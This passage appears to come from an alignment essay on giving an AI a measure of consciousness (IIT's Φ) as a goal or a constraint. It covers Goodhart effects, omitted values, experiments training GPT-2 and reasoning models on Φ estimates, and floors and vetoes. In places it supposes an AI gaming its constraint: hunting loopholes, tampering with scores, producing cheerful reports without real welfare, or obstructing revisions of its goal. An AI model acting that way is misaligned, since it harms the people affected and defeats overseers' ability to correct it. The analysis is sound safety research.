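where a is the variance of the true values, b is the variance of the errors, and c is their covariance, which is negative if better systems tend to have lower errors. The normal version of the model above has a = b = 1 and c = 0, which gives ½. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, and in that case the share is always positive. Without that assumption it need not be. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true values (b = 4) and c is −1.5, the share is −¼, so each extra point of score lowers the average true value by a quarter of a point. A measure that overrated simple hardware and underrated rich minds would have this kind of covariance. Heavy tails can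 make matters worse still, and Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which optimisation drives the true value all the way to its minimum.

A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how badly a reasonable-looking measure can fail when it is optimised. They generated 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user, and scored them with a measure that underestimated how much the content would change the user's tastes. The measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The version with the highest score gave a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

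### Which case Φ resembles

Φ has an extremely heavy tail because it grows so fast with size. Take Mayeux's rings of XOR gates, and suppose that the AI comes across rings of every size but that each extra gate halves the chance. A ring of N gates has a Φ of roughly 2<sup>N²/2</sup> by the estimate given earlier, so the probability of finding a Φ above x is about

2<sup>−√(2 log₂ x)</sup>

This falls more slowly than any power of x. The AI would find a Φ above 10<sup>238</sup> about once in a trillion rings. The heavy-tailed errors in the table would reach that size about once in 10<sup>714</sup> systems.

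A heavy-tailed score does no harm if the true value has the same tail. If strong IIT is correct and Φ measures the amount of experience exactly, the score has no error and the large ring is as valuable as its score indicates. But if experience grows in proportion to the number of gates, a ring of 40 has only as much experience as two rings of 20, while by the same estimate its Φ is about 10<sup>180</sup> times their combined Φ. Nearly all of its score is then error, and the error grows as the AI adds gates. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues does not strictly cover errors that depend on the size of the system, but the outcome is similar. PCI results from human brains cannot show which of these assumptions is right, so there is no good reason to trust the extreme scores.

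Telling the AI to allow for uncertainty may not help. Suppose its designers assign a 1% chance to Φ being the right measure and a 99% chance to the number of gates being the right one, counting one gate as one ibit. An AI that maximised the expected amount of experience would still act almost exactly as if it were certain of Φ and build the largest ring it could, because 1% of 10<sup>238</sup> is far more than 99% of 40.

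The designers could compress the scale instead. Kwa and colleagues mention that rescaling can sometimes remove a heavy tail, but warn that it distorts the goal if the true value is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards has no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. With Φ, the scale also determines what the AI builds. The logarithm of Φ for one ring of 40 is still higher than the sum of the logarithms for two rings of 20. Taking the logarithm a second time reverses the order, so the AI would score higher by building many small subjects. IIT gives no reason to use either scale.

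### What a perfect measure of experience would leave out

Even a perfect measure of pleasant experience would be an incomplete goal for someone who also cares about other things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed what happens when an AI's objective includes only some of the things a person values. In their model, more of each thing is always better for the person, but resources are limited, so having less of one thing leaves room for more of another. The amount of each thing also cannot fall below a minimum.

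Suppose someone values pleasant experience, friendship, knowledge and freedom, and that 100 units of resources support them. The value of each is the square root of the number of units it gets. At the start, pleasant experience gets 10 units and the others get 30 each, so the total value is 19.6. An AI that maximises only pleasant experience takes resources equally from the other three.

| Resources for pleasant experience | Resources for each of the others | Total value |
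|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 19.6 |
| 25 | 25 | 20.0 |
| 60 | 13.3 | 18.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The AI improves the person's life at first but eventually halves its value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, everything the objective omits will be at its minimum in that state. This is true even if the AI gains very little by removing the last bit of friendship, because the objective gives it no reason to keep any.

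The paper's main theorem is that the AI will eventually push total value below any given level if two further conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, something the objective omits must have a low enough minimum. In the example, friendship cannot fall below zero, so the total never drops below 10. If the value of each thing were instead the logarithm of its share, a complete loss of friendship would be infinitely bad.

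People who value several things can reject these conditions. If each extra unit of pleasant experience matters as much as the last, more of it may never stop being worth the loss of everything else. If its share is counted directly instead of by its square root, the total rises from 26 at the start to 100 at the end, even though friendship, knowledge and freedom are gone. Pleasure may also depend on friendship, so that an AI could not easily reduce friendship without reducing pleasure. This would protect friendship only until the AI found a source of pleasure that used fewer resources.

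The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine is the usual argument that something would be lost. The machine gives anyone who plugs in any experience they like, such as having friends or making discoveries. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to have friends and not merely to feel as if they do. If that preference is reasonable, even a perfect measure of experience leaves out something important, since life in the machine could feel exactly like real life.

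A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, would reply that the list of four values counts the same thing several times. On this view, friendship is good because of how it feels to have friends, and knowledge is good because it is satisfying or helps people avoid suffering. The true goal then has only one component, so an objective that measures it perfectly leaves nothing out. The hedonist can also explain why people are reluctant to plug in: they may doubt that the machine would work, or prefer the life they know. For the second reason, someone who discovered that they had always been in the machine might not want to leave it.

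This reply weakens the argument from the machine without showing that hedonism is true. Even if hedonism were true, it would not justify maximising Φ, because hedonists care whether an experience is pleasant. The theorem does not directly apply to an AI that maximises the amount of experience and ignores its pleasantness, because hedonists think more experience is worse if the experience is agony.

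Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting people revise the objective as they see its effects. They prove that repeated revisions can keep improving outcomes if the AI does not waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. The AI must also not obstruct the revisions. Tegmark wanted a physical goal because it would stay the same however much the AI learned, but if nobody can revise the goal, people lose the protection that revisions provide.

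### How much an objective has to say

Marklund and colleagues proved a newer result about objectives that judge an AI only by outcomes. They compare a useless but harmless AI with a very capable AI pursuing an arbitrary goal, which does much worse. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. To avoid catastrophe, a very capable AI's objective must carry at least this much information about what people want:

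bits ≥ D / p

D grows with the difficulty of singling out an acceptable outcome. The AI may not be able to bring about the outcome its designers describe, so they also have to describe alternatives. Each outcome has some chance of being achievable by the AI, averaged over the ways the world might be, and p is the highest of these chances. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale that runs up to 1, optimising an arbitrary goal scores about a millionth, and p is also a millionth. D is then about 9 bits, and the objective needs at least 9 million bits, or about a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues use far less favourable numbers for an AI that runs a company's software, and get millions or billions of terabytes.

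A formula for consciousness contains very little information by comparison. But the theorem assumes that the designers can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting outcomes within a known group have the same value, though the value of one group still gives no information about the value of another. A hedonist would reject both versions, because a short and correct formula for pleasure would determine the value of every outcome. The theorem therefore shows what follows if human values are complicated, but it doesn't prove that they are.

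Marklund and colleagues also found that an imperfect objective can be useful to a less capable AI. If a penalty keeps the AI close to harmless behaviour, some objectives that contain very little information give better results than doing nothing useful.

### GPT-2 with an estimate of Φ

Two research teams have trained language models on quantities from integrated information theory. In *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers*, Miyanishi and Mitani (2024) imagined a superintelligence whose goal is to raise its own Φ while still doing the job people gave it. They simulated this with GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019. They trained it for one pass through WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, on an objective that combined text prediction with an estimate of Φ.

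To calculate the estimate for the text, the program first works out how much information the words so far carry about the next one. It then splits the system in two and subtracts the information each part carries about its own next state. It searches for the split that gives the lowest result.

Miyanishi and Mitani argue that this goal is nearly the same as ordinary text prediction. If the estimate is far above zero, the amounts subtracted must be small compared with the total, so the estimate roughly equals the information that earlier words carry about the next one. A model increases this information by predicting better. The two parts of the objective moved together closely during training, and the line relating them had a slope of −0.92.

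But the estimate stayed negative throughout, so the condition for the argument never held. Miyanishi and Mitani interpret the negative values as a sign that GPT-2 has too little cause-effect power to behave like a conscious agent. Another possible explanation is that ordinary text is very repetitive. Unlike IIT's own φs, which cannot fall below zero, the estimate goes negative whenever the parts carry enough of the same information. For example, if two units are always in the same state as each other and never change, the pair carries 1 bit of information about its next state, and so does each unit alone, which gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

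The paper also reports no run on text prediction alone, so readers cannot tell whether the estimate of Φ changed the model at all.

### A reward for intrinsic information

Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, reported larger experiments. They first rewarded a three-billion-parameter model for Φ itself, calculated with the standard software, while it learned to solve school mathematics problems. The calculation took so much computing power that they could use only three on/off units. Accuracy hardly changed, and the answers shortened less than with a reward for correct answers alone.

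Akbari and colleagues then dropped the test for integration and kept only intrinsic information, the cause and effect information from the early steps of IIT's calculation. They obtained it from the model's answers as follows:

1. Take the model's internal representation of each token (a word or part of a word) and adjust it for the question.
2. Compress the representation to four or five numbers, and count each number as "on" if it is above the average and "off" otherwise.
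3. Count how often each pattern of on and off follows each other pattern in the model's answers to the same question. This gives a table of transition probabilities.
4. Use the table to calculate the cause and effect information of each token, and add them up over the whole answer.

They used this reward, along with a reward of 1 for each correct final answer, to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The table gives the average length of the model's answers in tokens, followed by its accuracy. MATH-500 resembles the training problems, Countdown is a number puzzle, and GPQA-Diamond has difficult science questions.

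| Training | MATH-500 | Countdown | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 2,831; 89% | 1,189; 30% | 5,753; 17% |
| Correct answers only | 2,930; 90% | 2,283; 37% | 5,172; 40% |
| Greater certainty about each token | 2,889; 92% | 3,123; 43% | 6,142; 38% |
| Correct answers and intrinsic information, 4 units | 2,248; 89% | 1,078; 35% | 3,988; 23% |
| Correct answers and intrinsic information, 5 units | 2,059; 89% | 1,068; 30% | 4,846; 23% |

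The answers became up to 31% shorter than the original model's, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. But the model trained only on correct answers is the better comparison, because it isolates the effect of adding intrinsic information. Compared with that model, the extra reward lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on the science questions and by up to 7 on Countdown. The extra reward also reduced the benefit of asking repeatedly. When each model answered every Countdown question five times and the majority answer counted, the original model scored 58% and the two with the extra reward scored 39% and 33%.

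Akbari and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to the reward, which favours text in which each token strongly constrains its neighbours and so discourages padding. Part of the effect may come from how they built the table of probabilities. A pattern that occurs only once in the data has only one successor, so the table gives that successor a probability of 1. In earlier tests with a separate table for each answer, where such patterns would be most common, answers became about 60% shorter and accuracy fell by 9%. With one table for a whole batch of answers, they did not become shorter. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that optimising this reward too strongly can reduce accuracy, a small example of Goodhart's law.

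Neither team claims to have made a model conscious. Miyanishi and Mitani call the consciousness in their title superficial because the model affects its own later states only through the text it writes. Akbari and colleagues say that the features they reward do not imply consciousness. IIT also gives no reason to think the training made the models conscious, since it did not change how the chips were wired. Intrinsic information does not test for unity, because the separate pair described earlier has as much of it as the mutual pair.

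Functionalists could allow that training might make a language model conscious, but these experiments would give them little evidence of it either. Both scores measure patterns in sequences of words, and shorter or more predictable text is not evidence that anything feels different to the system producing it.

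## Using a measure to protect existing minds instead of maximising it

Most of the failures described so far come from an AI pushing a score as high as it can. An AI could instead pursue some other objective, such as curing diseases, and use a measure of consciousness only as a constraint. The constraint could take several forms:

- a floor, below which no existing person's score may fall;
- a veto on any plan that would lower a person's score;
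- a clearance test, which the AI applies to a computation before running it, to make sure that the computation has no experience.

A floor requires less of the measure than maximisation does. The AI gains nothing by raising a score that is already high enough, so the measure has to be accurate for people, who are the source of nearly all the evidence, but not for rings of XOR gates.

### Vetoing plans

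Johnson's 2015 list of uses for valence research includes a "sanity check" on an AI's plans. People would ask the AI how a plan would affect whatever physical pattern corresponds to pleasure. If the plan would greatly reduce that pattern, it is probably a bad idea. This could work even if pleasure is not the main thing people value, because most disasters that destroy freedom or friendship also make people miserable.

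The check works better as a warning than as proof of safety. It would flag giving a patient an honest but upsetting diagnosis, but not replacing everyone with hedonium, unless it was applied to each person separately. It also relies on the AI's own forecast and on a formula for pleasure that nobody has yet confirmed.

A strict veto also needs a baseline. People age and die, so if the AI compares a person's future score with today's, every plan fails, including doing nothing. If it compares the plan with doing nothing, it may leave a drowning person in the water, because that is what would happen if it did nothing. The designers also have to allow a little risk, because almost any plan that affects everyone carries some chance of killing each person. Even a one-in-a-billion chance for each of 8 billion people would kill eight of them on average. The AI can then use all of the permitted risk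 on whatever serves its objective.

### Clearing a computation

In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a danger that floors and vetoes for existing people would not cover. An AI that tries to predict people will look for accurate models of them, and the most accurate model of a person may be detailed enough to be a person. If asked whether it was conscious, the model would answer yes for much the same reason as the original. Because an AI considers and discards many hypotheses, it might create trillions of people and delete each one when that model's predictions failed.

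Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a test that gives 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else. A result of 0 therefore proves that a computation is not a person. The test may wrongly flag any number of harmless computations, so a result of 1 proves nothing. In theory, its designers would only need to understand consciousness well enough to recognise some things that definitely lack it. Yudkowsky suspected that in practice nobody can clear up only part of their confusion about consciousness.

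A test that always gave 1 would satisfy the definition but be useless. A useful test has to classify some complex programs as not being people, including programs that model people well enough for the AI's purposes. Yudkowsky said he had no nontrivial test. A LessWrong comment by Bogdan Butnaru adds that the test must not itself create a person while examining a program. This rules out running the program to see what happens. It also makes leaving the problem to the AI risky, because the AI would have to work out what consciousness is without simulating anything conscious.

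Yudkowsky would let the AI use several tests and run a computation if any one of them gives 0, meaning that the computation is not a person. That is safe only if every test is extremely reliable. If ten tests each wrongly clear one person in a thousand, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly clear about one in a hundred.

### Could Φ be the test?

It can be easy to prove that a network has no integrated information (Φ), because a network without loops has none and a program can quickly check for loops. But Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, expect an ordinary computer to have very little Φ whatever program it runs. Barrett and colleagues add that IIT implies that conscious or barely conscious patches tile all of space.

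A test that required a Φ of exactly zero would therefore never clear a physical computer of being conscious. A test that tolerated a tiny amount would clear every program on an ordinary computer, including a perfect simulation of a person. Neither test could distinguish one program from another, as Yudkowsky's AI needs to do.

Tononi and Koch would accept that the simulation is safe to run and delete. Functionalists would say that the test had allowed a person to be deleted. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) reject the inference that something is not conscious because it is a simulation, though they do not claim that simulated brains are conscious. They argue that treating a computer's hardware elements as its units is a choice made from outside the system. A unit could instead be a combination of several hardware variables, and IIT's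 calculation might give a different result for such units.

Yudkowsky's rule that a single 0 is enough to clear a program suits tests that everyone already trusts. When the tests come from rival theories, the AI should need a 0 from every theory its designers take seriously. The AI could then clear far fewer programs. Requiring a 0 from Φ would add little protection, because every program on an ordinary computer would pass that test.

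### A sleeping person

A floor on Φ would also have to allow for ordinary changes in a person's score. In deep, dreamless sleep, regions of the cortex affect each other less, and the large complex that supports waking experience breaks up. Tononi and Koch think that some small complex in the sleeping brain probably still has a Φ above zero, though far below the waking level. They give a similar explanation for some kinds of general anaesthesia.

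*Carving Nature at Its Joints* objects that IIT has trouble explaining how a whole brain can be unconscious, presumably because some network in it always has the highest score. Tononi and Koch would answer that a trace of experience may remain, just as matter one degree above absolute zero still contains some heat. Someone who thinks dreamless sleep involves no experience at all would reject this answer.

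A floor on a person's score at every moment would forbid sleep. A floor on the daily average makes more sense. Suppose someone scores 100 while awake and 10 while asleep. With 16 waking hours, their average is 70. If they spend two of those waking hours under anaesthesia for an operation, scoring zero, the average falls to 61.7. A floor of 60 allows both days, but it also allows an AI to keep someone at 300 for five hours and at zero for the other nineteen, which averages 62.5.

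The floor also has to apply to the person, not the complex. The neurons in the main complex can change from moment to moment, and in deep sleep the complex disappears. If the AI protected only complexes with a high Φ, people would lose their protection every night, and killing a sleeping person would hardly change the world's current total Φ. The AI has to protect what the brain will be able to do when the person wakes up.

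### Two people with joined brains

About 200 million fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) showed in a simple model that cutting the connections between the halves of one large complex splits it into two smaller ones. Tononi and Koch predict that if the fibres in a real brain gradually became less effective, one mind would at some point suddenly become two.

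Koch described the reverse in a June 2025 debate with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor (transcribed in Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist Christof Koch proposes a bold brain experiment*, 2025). Engineers would connect the two men's brains with more and more fibres. At first Koch would see through Egnor's eyes but still be Koch. Past some threshold, both men would disappear, and a single mind with four hemispheres and two mouths would take their place.

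Exclusion makes the change so abrupt. Suppose each brain has a φs of 5. There are two subjects while the joined pair has a φs of 4.9, but only one once a few more fibres raise it to 5.1, although hardly anything within either brain has changed. Ordinary conversation does not merge two people in this way, because their φs as a pair is far lower than each person's alone.

Egnor replied that the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan are already a natural version of the experiment. A bridge connects their thalami, deep in the brain. They share some vision and touch, yet they have different personalities and sometimes fight. Koch pointed out that each twin has her own pair of cortical hemispheres, so he too would count two minds, and the twins don't test his prediction. Egnor believes that the intellect is immaterial and would presumably expect both people to survive however many fibres joined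 their brains.

In *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, Blackmon (2021) objects to exclusion itself. Under IIT, one system can be conscious while an exact physical duplicate of it is not, because the duplicate is part of a larger system that has more integrated information. Blackmon concludes that IIT should allow conscious systems to overlap, in which case Koch and Egnor could both survive within the larger mind. Barrett and colleagues defend exclusion against a similar objection, arguing that experience can depend on the surrounding matter and still be independent of any observer's point of view.

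### A person copied into a computer

IIT implies that an exact simulation of someone's brain on a conventional computer would have almost no experience, although hardware wired like a brain could have as much as the brain does. Tononi and Koch compare the simulation to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer running it.

A floor on Φ would stop an AI from replacing living people with simulations, which is what someone who accepts IIT would want. It would not protect a simulated person who already exists, since deleting one would barely change any score. Functionalists would say the floor permits killing. Kanai and Ma would first ask whether the simulation reproduces the brain's internal organisation, including how each part would respond if someone interfered with it. They leave open whether IIT's exclusion postulate is true. If it is false, a simulation could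 have experience at its own level of description, whatever is true of the underlying transistors.

The wording of the floor matters a great deal even if IIT is right about all three cases.

| What must not fall below the floor | Two hours of anaesthesia | Joining two brains into one subject | Replacing a person with a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's score at every moment | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
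| Each person's daily average | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Daily average of whichever subject includes the person's brain | Allowed | Allowed if the new subject scores high enough | Forbidden |
| The world's total | Allowed | Allowed if the total stays high enough | Allowed if the AI adds enough Φ elsewhere |

### The cheapest way to satisfy a floor

An AI under a constraint still pursues its objective as well as it can. Keeping people above the floor takes resources that it could use for that objective, so it will tend to do this with as few as possible. If the floor is set in Φ, it could need very few. Tononi and Koch predict that a cortex in which most of the main neurons are nearly silent could still support experience, because silent neurons count under IIT. An AI could keep people lying in dark rooms, with healthy brains and nothing to do, and might never let them fall below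 the floor.

Errors in the measure also matter more as the AI considers more plans. Suppose a veto misses 1% of harmful plans at random, and every harmful plan serves the AI's objective better than any safe one. If the AI considers ten harmful plans, there is about a 10% chance that at least one gets through. If it considers 900, the chance is 99.99%. If any get through, the AI picks a harmful plan, even though it has not tried to deceive anyone. An AI that understood its constraint well enough might also look for loopholes deliberately, as Tegmark feared.

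Designers can reduce this pressure by letting the AI consider fewer plans and by setting the floor well above the level that would worry them. They can also give the AI an objective that it can finish, such as making a million doses of a vaccine, so that it has little to gain from a harmful plan. If separate programs or people measure the scores, the AI has fewer chances to tamper with them. The pressure is weakest when leaving people alone interferes with the AI's objective less than any other way of meeting the floor. That depends on what else the AI could do with the space and energy that people use.

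### Translating a goal about experience

All of these constraints assume that the AI can find experience in its model of the world, which it may never be able to do. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* (2025) that experts do not know whether advanced AI systems will be conscious, and that society will not know either. A more capable AI might do better, but that is not guaranteed.

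The map that de Blanc proposed in 2011 gives each state in the new model a set of probabilities over the states in the old one. The value of the new state is the average value of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. A program sets the probabilities, without using the states' names, so that the two models match as closely as possible in how each action changes the world and what the agent's sensors detect.

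This works for a corridor because the right-hand end behaves differently from the middle. Experience may make no such difference. Suppose the old model has one state for a conscious person and another for a person who behaves identically but feels nothing. Each state stays as it is over time, and the goal gives them values of 1 and 0. The new model has a single state, a person described in purely physical terms. Let q be the probability that the map assigns to the conscious state. For each action, the mismatch between the models is

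−log₂ q − log₂(1 − q)

which is smallest when q is ½. Every person therefore gets a value of ½, and no further evidence about consciousness can change it. If the programmers had divided the unfeeling state into two equally idle varieties, the value would have been ⅓. A functionalist would reply that the unfeeling state was never possible, so the fault lies in the old model.

De Blanc also considered defining a goal by what the agent's sensors detect, since the possible sensor readings stay the same when the agent's model of the world changes. He found this unsatisfactory because the agent might manipulate the signal instead of improving the world. If the goal concerned conscious experience, the signal would be what people say about how they feel, and an AI could produce cheerful reports without making anyone happy.

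*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a stricter kind of translation. Each model describes a case with a list of numbers, one for each feature, and the translation Ψ (the Greek letter psi) computes each old feature as a weighted sum of the new ones. It must satisfy

Ψ(new description) = old description

in every case. If the new model describes the conscious person and the unfeeling one identically, Ψ has to give the same answer for both. Their old descriptions differ, so no such translation exists. For an AI, this may be a better outcome than a value of ½, because it could recognise that its goal had not carried over and ask people what to do.

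### If experience is an illusion

Illusionists hold that there is nothing it is like to be anyone, in the sense most philosophers mean, and that brains mistakenly represent themselves as having experience. Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish have defended versions of this view.

An AI that came to accept illusionism would be in the same position as Tegmark's AI that discovers there are no souls. If everyone's amount of experience has always been zero, a veto would allow every plan because none can lower that amount, while a floor above zero would forbid every plan because no future could meet it. A floor on Φ would still be defined, but its designers' reason for choosing Φ would no longer hold.

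Illusionists can still consider torture harmful. They can hold that pain is bad because people in pain are distressed, want it to stop and struggle to think about anything else. A more robust instruction would therefore tell the AI to protect people from the states they call pain, whatever those states turn out to be. Someone who believes experience is real might object that this would also protect a machine that is organised like a suffering person but feels nothing.

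The problem may be smaller if an AI is only unsure about illusionism. If its designers think that nothing matters under illusionism, that possibility adds zero to the value of every plan, so it does not affect which plan is best.

### Following one theory or weighing several

An AI that follows one theory of consciousness inherits all of that theory's mistakes. It could instead give each theory a credence (a probability of being right) and average the theories' estimates, weighted by credence. *From cacophony to hierarchy* uses this approach to estimate the probability that a system can be conscious. A theory with a credence of 1% can change that average by at most 0.01, because probabilities run from 0 to 1.

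Amounts of consciousness have no such limit, so a 1% credence in Φ was enough to make the AI in an earlier example build the largest ring it could. A far smaller credence can have the same effect. Suppose an AI can either keep 8 billion people alive or use their matter to build a grid of logic gates. The AI is almost certain that each person counts as 1 and the grid as 0, but it gives a one-in-a-million credence to a theory on which the grid counts as 10<sup>20</sup>.

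| Plan | Likely theory (99.9999%) | Unlikely theory (0.0001%) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the people | 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Build the grid | 0 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |

The grid scores 12,500 times higher. If the AI can make the grid bigger, lowering the credence helps only temporarily. Setting a separate minimum score for each person avoids the problem, because no amount of Φ in a grid can make up for one person's score falling below that minimum.

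Designers who want to keep the weighted sum could limit the scores. Capping each subject's score at 1 would not be enough, because the AI could build 10<sup>17</sup> small grids instead of a large one. Even at a one-in-a-million credence, the grids would be worth 10<sup>11</sup>, over twelve times as much as the people.

Limiting each theory's total works better. The AI could rescale every theory's scores so that the worst available plan gets 0 and the best gets 1. The unlikely theory can then contribute at most 0.000001, and the AI keeps the people. But the result now depends on which plans are on the list. The next table shows two theories' original scores for three plans, followed by the weighted sums after rescaling.

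| Plan | Theory 1 (60%) | Theory 2 (40%) | Sum with only A and B | Sum with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| C | −90 | 0 | – | 0 |

Plan C is terrible according to theory 1 and no better than A according to theory 2, so there is no reason to choose it. But adding it to the list shrinks the difference between A and B on theory 1's scale, and B overtakes A. An AI could therefore change its decision just by thinking of a worse option. Its designers could prevent this by fixing each scale in advance with a standard set of outcomes, but they would then have to decide how to score outcomes beyond the ends of the scale. If they cut the scores off there, the AI would ignore any further gain or loss, however many lives it involved.

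If the measure only decides which systems receive a minimum level of protection, the designers don't need a scale for amounts of consciousness. They could protect every system with at least a 10% probability of being conscious, for example. The illustrative figures for current language models in *From cacophony to hierarchy* vary so widely that the choice of assumptions would decide whether those models were protected. Leaving out conscious AI systems could allow suffering on an enormous scale, because people can copy such systems and run them very fast. Protecting unconscious ones could divert resources from people and animals and make it harder to monitor and test AI systems for safety.
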